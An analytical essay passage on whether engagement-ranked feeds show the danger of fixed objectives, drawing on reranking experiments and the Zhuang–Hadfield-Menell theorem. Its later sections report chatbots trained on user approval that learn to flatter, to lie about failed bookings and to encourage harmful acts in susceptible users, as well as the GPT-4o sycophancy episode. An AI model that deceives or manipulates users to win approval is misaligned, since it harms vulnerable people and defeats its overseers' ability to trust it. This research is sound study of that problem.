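The finding of 6 November 2026 against TikTok's "For You" feed deals more directly with how videos are ranked. The Commission objects that the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they prefer. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official told journalists the investigation was addressing a business model built on engagement.

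None of these findings is final, and the companies can still contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose fines of up to 6% of their worldwide revenue. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the case against Meta contestable. The cases depend on whether the companies took a risk seriously enough, which they may have failed to do even if the average harm is small. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. When a teenager with an eating disorder pauses over a weight-loss video, the pause shows attention but is very poor evidence that the video would help, and a ranking based on viewing time can't distinguish between the two.

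## What happens when the objective is changed?

In its remedy for TikTok, the European Commission assumes that a feed with a different objective would do less harm. Researchers can test this assumption for any harm they can measure. For example, if engagement ranking makes people dislike their political opponents, a ranking that also penalizes hostile posts should make them dislike those opponents less.

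Outsiders can't edit a platform's code, so they mostly change the feed with a browser extension, as in the toxic-content experiment. Because the platform has already chosen most of the posts in its usual way, these experiments add a goal to engagement ranking instead of replacing it. They are still a fair test of Russell's argument, because he blames the harm on what the objective leaves out.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

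In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the "For You" feeds of Americans on X. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

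After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts down the feed, so the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

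People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals that almost reach zero. They are also oddly similar, given that the first treatment removed far more posts than the second added. The added posts matched the reader's politics, which may have made them more potent.

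While scrolling, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, but by the end of the week the groups reported similar emotions. Most participants hadn't noticed any change to their feeds, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey came only a day after the experiment, and nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted.

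The experiment found no significant effect on engagement, but it was too small to rule out losses that would matter to a company. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a drop of about a sixth. Hostile posts didn't get more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. An engagement ranking may therefore promote hostile posts because they are political, whether or not the hostility itself attracts clicks.

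An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw Piccardi and colleagues' result as a direct challenge to Guess and colleagues, who found that a chronological feed didn't affect polarization. But a chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts they suspected of increasing polarization.

### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Researchers entered ideas for better feeds in a competition judged by a panel of experts. The organizers ran three of the entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to one of the five rankings or to a control group.

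Several of the rankings are designed to reward *bridging* posts, which appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose 40% of the home team's supporters and 2% of the visitors' like a post accusing the umpire of cheating, while 15% of each group like a photograph of a good catch. If the groups are equally large, 21% of all supporters like the accusation and 15% like the photograph, so ranking by likes puts the accusation first. A bridging-based ranking might score each post by the lower of its two group percentages, which puts the photograph first, with 15% to the accusation's 2%.

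*Diverse Approval* uses a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post. The software then replaces political posts in the feed with posts that score at least 3 with both, prioritizing those whose lower score is highest.

*Uprank Bridging* ranks posts and comments by how they are written. Classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded this arm, score each one for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the software orders them by their average score. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracts points for qualities such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage. In a list of 50 posts, either version moved a post by about 15 places on average.

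*Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that go against expectations, such as a story about Texas producing more solar energy than California. *Add News* inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, on subjects the person already sees. The inserted stories make up at most 15% of the feed.

The table compares each ranking with the control group. Lower polarization is better, and a negative number for experience means people reported worse experiences. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

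| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
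| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

As part of the pooled fall in polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 40 degrees, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That change on its own is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, but there is a significant change in the full index, which also covers how comfortable people are having friends from each party. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 measures only warmth towards the other party. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, about half of the narrowing seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party.

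All five rankings have estimates in the same direction, which suggests that many kinds of change might help. But this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five rankings were compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, every ranking would appear to help. The differences between the rankings are also too small to show which worked best. Among people who hadn't been using X, the pooled effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

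Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news didn't detectably change, but trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The experience index covers whether people reported making a meaningful connection, learning something useful, or seeing something that upset them or was bad for the world. Its decline came mostly from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. News is often depressing, and *Challenging Stereotypes* also removed political posts that people may have valued. Stray concedes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team never really tested the rankings on users before launch.

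### Did the new rankings cost engagement?

The changes in time are larger than they look, because on their computers participants spent only about six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. Use fell by around 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Total time on the three sites didn't change significantly.

However, the pooled figures for time are almost identical to those for the two *Uprank* rankings alone. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who started on the same schedule, and only those two rankings, which began a month before the others, shared the control group's assigned start date. A simple average of the five rankings gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X instead of 0.32, and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

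Even so, four of the five estimates for X are positive, two of them significantly so, and only *Diverse Approval* reduced use. If X's ranking were already the best possible at keeping people on the site, outsiders with a browser extension shouldn't have been able to increase the time people spent there. X's weighted mix of predicted actions may be a poor way to maximize minutes. But the extension couldn't measure phone use, so the increases could also come from people moving some of their use from phone to computer.

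The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could choose the objective themselves. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*, they assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 election. One feed limited the influence of users with extreme views. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that this feed reduced toxic posts compared with an engagement-based feed, although it wasn't programmed to look for toxicity. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did, and Northwestern University (2026) reports no significant difference in how much people posted, liked or shared.

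### What platforms have learned

Companies can run longer tests on far more people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what experts from seven large platforms were willing to share, along with leaked and published results. Most platforms already give substantial weight to quality scores, which come from paid raters or software that detects things like clickbait.

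Ranking for quality can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook switched off some of its quality terms for a random group of users. A month later they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and a test that short would probably have favoured the worse ranking in both cases.

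These results suggest that some of the damage from engagement ranking comes from measuring engagement over too short a period. Even a company that cared only about keeping its users would have had reason to demote low-quality posts. Dropping predicted engagement altogether reduces use much more. People whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days on a mostly chronological feed, but it was still falling when the test ended.

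Five of the seven platforms also used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Other companies, like YouTube, have to predict most people's answers. One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that frequent surveys annoy people. Several companies found that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term use, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

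Ranking changes rarely change broad outcomes such as well-being or polarization by as much as 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no effect on general well-being. Narrower goals are easier to reach. One platform reported that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it very hard to make people happier in general.

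### How much do small effects count against the claim?

American affective polarization has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations, and the five rankings reduced it by 0.027, or roughly 2% of that growth. If the old objective were a major cause of polarization, we might expect a better objective to reduce it more.

But the extension changed only a small part of what people saw. It recorded about 8.5 minutes of use a day on the three sites, while half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Stray also expects a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because friends would share less divisive material and politicians and journalists would write for the new feed. One-off exercises, such as talking to someone from the other party, narrow partisan feelings by an average of 5.4 degrees, but this wears off, whereas a platform can leave a ranking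 in place for years. For these reasons, 0.027 SD is a poor estimate of what a permanent change would do, although they don't establish that the effect would grow.

A successful remedy also doesn't prove what caused the problem. *Add News* might reduce polarization in a chronological feed too, in which case its success would be weak evidence that engagement ranking causes polarization. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it removed hostile content, which engagement ranking is known to promote. Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit found more hostility in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

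Putting these two findings together gives a modest estimate. Suppose engagement ranking is responsible for a quarter of the hostile posts people see. Removing 91% of such posts warmed people by 2.1 degrees, so removing a quarter of them might warm people by

2.1 × 25/91 = 0.6 degrees

Even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was too small to detect a change of that size reliably. Engagement ranking could therefore worsen feelings between parties while experiments with chronological feeds keep finding no effect. The estimate also limits how large the harm could plausibly be over a week or so, unless the ranking causes most of the hostility or has changed what people write.

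### Can the new objectives go wrong too?

Every new objective in these experiments depends on a measurement, and these measurements have their own flaws. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments, so a feed that used it would have rewarded people for writing more. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation that kept flagging constructive posts. *Add News* was meant to teach people about current events, but its users knew no more about them than the control group.

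None of the experiments gave writers time to exploit the new rules. Under *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, a post that scores 0.9 out of 1 for both insult and toxicity loses

0.9 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.225 points

A writer who adds a personal story and a line of sympathy, each also scoring 0.9, gains

0.9 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.30 points

The insult then ranks above a post with none of these qualities. If such a ranking were permanent, campaign staff would learn this as quickly as they learned what Facebook rewarded in 2018. Writers might also become kinder, as Stray hopes. Only a change to a whole platform could show which response is more common.

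Another weakness of bridging is that agreement isn't the same as truth or importance. A report of discrimination against a small group may matter a great deal to its members and hold little interest for everyone else, so a ranking that favours posts approved by both sides could show it to few people. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which a bridging-based feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A different ranking, designed to improve people's collective judgement, made their factual beliefs more accurate. Still, a 2020 Facebook study found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful and helpful, so wide approval is at least a useful sign of quality.

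Surveys are hard to game because the platform picks who answers, but the results depend on the wording, which the company also picks. People rate nearly everything 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube once offered answers running up to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Ranking by stated preference can also create an echo chamber, as it did in the Twitter audit. Penalizing a system for shifting users' preferences requires it to estimate tastes that it can't observe.

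Buttons such as "see less like this" avoid some of these problems because users say directly what they want. But on most platforms only a few percent of people use them, and some people report posts just to silence an opponent. Defaults matter much more than optional controls. When Meta let people choose to hide "like" counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

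Platforms reduce these risks by combining several signals, so that a fault in one matters less, and by changing the weights when something goes wrong. Knowing when to change them requires a separate measure of whether the feed serves people well, and outsiders seldom know which measure a company uses. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US Policy Two Pager* (2025) proposes that platforms publish their ranking weights and their measures of long-term user value. Researchers could then check whether a change such as YouTube's demotion of trashy videos helped viewers or only increased watch time.

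## Are recommender systems a fair example of the danger of fixed objectives?

Russell uses feeds to support his prediction that the more capable a machine is, the more damage it will do by pursuing an objective that leaves out something people care about. Even if feeds do cause the modest harms that the better experiments found, those harms support his prediction only if they come from the incomplete objective and a more capable system with the same objective would cause more of them.

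### What happens to the goods left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several goods and always prefers more of each. The goods compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A machine's objective counts only some of the goods, and the machine keeps raising its score until it is as close as possible to the maximum.

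If the machine settles on a final state, every good left out of its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to get more of a good that the objective includes.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off. First, however low we set the standard for a tolerable world, pushing any good far enough must eventually make the world impossible or intolerable. Diminishing returns can have this effect. Second, some good left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough.

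Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and limited attention and screen space mean that

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so the objective is A + B. Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being.

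| Stage | A | B | C | D | Machine's score (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine raises the total, because the chronological feed had too little of what the objective measures. After the halfway stage, its score keeps rising but the total falls, ending lower than it was at the start.

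The loss is small because a negative value would use up resources too, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero wouldn't help the machine maximize its objective. If the objective also counted diversity, the final total would be 17.3, better than the chronological feed's. An incomplete objective can therefore be an improvement even when fully optimized. The result is disastrous only if the objective omits a good that can keep falling and keeps freeing resources as it falls.

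### Which of these assumptions hold for feeds?

Engagement certainly leaves out things people care about, but it is less clear whether those things compete with engagement. Posts do compete for the top spot, but when YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time eventually rose, so better videos and more viewing didn't conflict in that case.

Feeds also fall short of the best possible score. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, outsiders using a browser extension seem to have increased the time people spent on X. A feed like that might still be at an early stage of optimization, where a higher score also benefits users.

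Users can also leave, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and this limits how far their own enjoyment can fall. The option to leave gives less protection to students who stay on TikTok only because everyone else does, and none to people who never use a platform but live with its effects on politics. The theorem therefore applies best to harms that don't drive users away.

### Recommenders don't make plans

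In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that improving recommenders would be good practice for making advanced AI safe. Both tasks require a system to learn what people value from limited feedback. They guessed, with little confidence, that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for advanced AI.

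The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was not persuaded. Shah thought the core of the larger problem is that an advanced system would act deliberately and make new plans in unfamiliar situations, which recommenders don't do. Shah was also unconvinced by the arguments that recommenders cause harm, and in 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence was weak.

One answer to Shah is that selection can produce harmful behaviour without planning. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection produced learners that gave up immediate rewards for later ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't require planning either, because it assumes only that the machine's score approaches the maximum.

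A recommender produced by selection mostly repeats what worked in training. It can't foresee that an engineer is about to change its weights, or find a way to prevent the change. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that a machine with the wrong objective would resist correction, and feeds provide no evidence about that. When X changes its weights, the feed changes too. At Facebook, executives rather than the recommender resisted changing the 2018 formula.

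### Companies keep changing the objective

X changed some of its weights several times in 2026, so its objective was not fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such revisions can prevent the loss. At each stage, the person should tell the machine to pursue the goods that add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the example, a little more attention spent on revenue or engagement quality adds seven times as much value as the same amount spent on diversity or well-being, so the right objective is A + B. The machine should stop when all four reach 5. The proof assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources and that the person revises the objective before the machine has gone too far.

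A company that judges its feed by A + B would not stop at that stage, because that score is still rising. Revising the objective helps only if the revisions add what it left out, and a company could revise its objective every week without doing that. A complete objective could stay fixed forever without doing harm. Shah makes the related point that people distrust fixed objectives because they expect to get them wrong, since a correct one would have to contain so much information.

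Companies don't always protect the number they have been maximizing. YouTube accepted fewer views when it switched to watch time, but Facebook took years to change its 2018 formula.

Vendrov and Nixon argue that progress has been slow for economic reasons. If companies could easily make money from recommenders that served people's values, they would already have built them. They think the research is difficult and a public good, so a company that paid for it would also be helping its competitors. They expect companies to invest heavily once somebody proves that such systems are practical and profitable. Their argument gives little hope of fixing harms that neither drive users away nor damage the company's reputation.

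### Is the business model to blame?

A feed that keeps people looking at advertisements may be doing what its owner wants. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, delegates a task to an agent who may not act in the principal's interest. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the problem of giving AI the right objective in the same terms. A feed can serve one principal well and another badly, so we need to know whether its principal is the company or the user.

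Some of the best-known failures were bad for both the companies and their users. YouTube didn't want misleading thumbnails, and Facebook didn't want quarrels under political posts. These cases fit Russell's argument well, because the designers left something out of the objective and the system's users exploited the gap. Meta's old targets for time spent fit it less well. If executives want more minutes and the feed delivers them, describing what the executives want more carefully won't help users.

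Perhaps the relevant optimizer is the company together with its algorithm. Together they use A/B tests to pursue profit, which leaves out much of what people value, and they can plan because the company includes people. This answers Shah's objection about planning, but it also makes the example less specific to AI. A profit-seeking tabloid newspaper fits the description too, although a recommendation algorithm works faster and shows each reader a different selection.

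Some harms may occur without a ranking algorithm or advertising. Shah recalls a podcast interview in which the host told the technology critic Tristan Harris that WhatsApp had no advertisements or recommender system and still had bad outcomes. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible. The example is a reason to doubt that engagement ranking causes everything people blame on it.

### Better than random posts

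It seems odd to cite recommender systems as proof of the danger of fixed objectives when most of their users would be worse off without them. People would almost certainly rather have YouTube's recommendations than videos picked at random. In Kalra's experiment, people used the platform much less when it showed them random posts.

But random selection from millions of posts is a very weak baseline. In the theorem's example, even the final state is better than many ways of wasting the same resources, yet it is much worse than the state halfway through the process. A recommender can help people find good videos and also keep them watching for longer than they would like. Some people turn off YouTube's recommendations for that reason. Russell's argument requires only that the objective causes harm that a better one would avoid, not that feeds are worse than nothing.

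A subscription service such as Netflix has less reason to waste its customers' time, because it earns money from people who think the service is worth paying for. If they pay for what they want, its interests are close to theirs. This suggests that a company's source of income can matter as much as its ranking method.

### Training chatbots on thumbs-up

A chatbot has many more ways to raise its score than a feed does, because it can write a new reply for each person instead of choosing from existing posts. If Russell is right that a fixed objective does more harm in a more capable system, training a chatbot on users' approval should produce worse behaviour than feeds have shown.

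*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
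|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

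The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice setting comes closest to Russell's strategy claim, because the chatbot earned better ratings later in the conversation by changing what the user did. However, the researchers call this setting unrealistic, and most of what the chatbot learned in other settings won immediate approval. When they trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, perhaps because the training was unstable.

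In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Suppose that encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of susceptible users and 20% of others, and that sensible advice gets one from 30% of susceptible users and 80% of others. The average approval is then

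sensible advice for everyone: 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 79.0%

encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 21.4%

encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 80.2%

A chatbot that can't tell the users apart gets its best ratings by giving everyone sensible advice, but if it can tell them apart, it gains another 1.2 percentage points by harming a few of them. Greater capability makes the same objective more dangerous here, and the company would see only a small improvement in its ratings.

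The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

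As with the simulated recommenders, the researchers built in the weakness that the chatbot exploited. Real users might punish such replies, and nobody knows how many would reward them. The targeting result makes this less of a problem, since a small minority of users who reward them is enough to produce the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in larger models, but they tuned that training less carefully, so the results can't show whether the behaviour gets worse with model size.

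*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) looks at training for user satisfaction when some users want validation and others don't. It reproduces the targeting that Williams and colleagues found and compares it with the more usual case, in which the chatbot can't tell which users want validation. In that case, the chatbot becomes more likely to side with every user. A chatbot that can't tell users apart may therefore do milder harm to more people.

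### The update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

One cause was probably a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's tests looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term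 feedback".

The *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. The Decoder reports from the same investigation that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of them died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. The company had also begun receiving troubling messages in March, so the April update can't explain all of them.

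This is the closest real parallel to the feeds. A company added a measure of approval to the objective, the measure improved, and the product got worse in a way the measure didn't detect. The company fixed the problem far faster than Facebook did, though, because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the chatbot. A version that flattered only the most susceptible 2% of users might have lasted much longer.

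When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt by users who found its successor cold. Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that could be 100,000 people. They used it and also said they wanted it, so adding stated preferences to the objective wouldn't necessarily have removed GPT-4o's flattery.

### Approval of conversations that may do harm

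Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They searched for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

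In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, users gave above-average ratings to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed regret. But they were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the users didn't know it was false. So a company can use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not harm that works by misleading them.

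Few users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. The researchers also couldn't compare these ratings with those a more careful reply would have received. They therefore tested the kind of model that companies use to score replies in training, this one trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit risky replies. This selection barely changed how common risky replies were. The broader objective seems to have removed most of the incentive for such replies without creating an incentive against them.

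### Does more capability make the problem worse?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a newer theoretical argument that fixed objectives are dangerous. They consider machines with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable machine of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. A machine that acts at random is safe because it isn't competent enough to do much damage.

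Designers need so much information because they don't know which outcomes the machine will be able to reach. Suppose it takes 20 bits to identify one safe outcome, and any given outcome has a one in a million chance of being reachable. The designers then need to identify about a million safe outcomes, which takes around 20 million bits. The proof assumes that learning about one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. People's values are more regular than that, so a machine could probably learn them from less information.

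Marklund and colleagues also prove that a machine with limited capability can do some good with a flawed objective, and they note that most known cases of machines exploiting such flaws have been harmless and easy to fix. Feeds broadly fit this description. They help people find things they like, the harms measured in experiments are mostly small, and YouTube could reduce clickbait by changing what its recommender predicted. But this doesn't confirm the prediction about more capable machines, because we would also expect small harms if incomplete objectives were never very dangerous.

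The evidence from chatbots supports Russell more directly, but nobody has increased a system's capability while keeping its objective and its users the same. In Sharma and colleagues' data, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, while Claude was improving. The researchers can't say why, and people may have become more comfortable telling a chatbot about their troubles.

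More capable AI can also make better objectives possible. Companies came to rely on clicks partly because their software couldn't judge what a post said. Piccardi and colleagues have since used language models to identify hostile posts and move them down a feed, and better models might predict what people would want on reflection. This helps only if companies use those predictions to revise what their systems optimize for. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual revision as a way to avoid catastrophe, but leave open when it would work.
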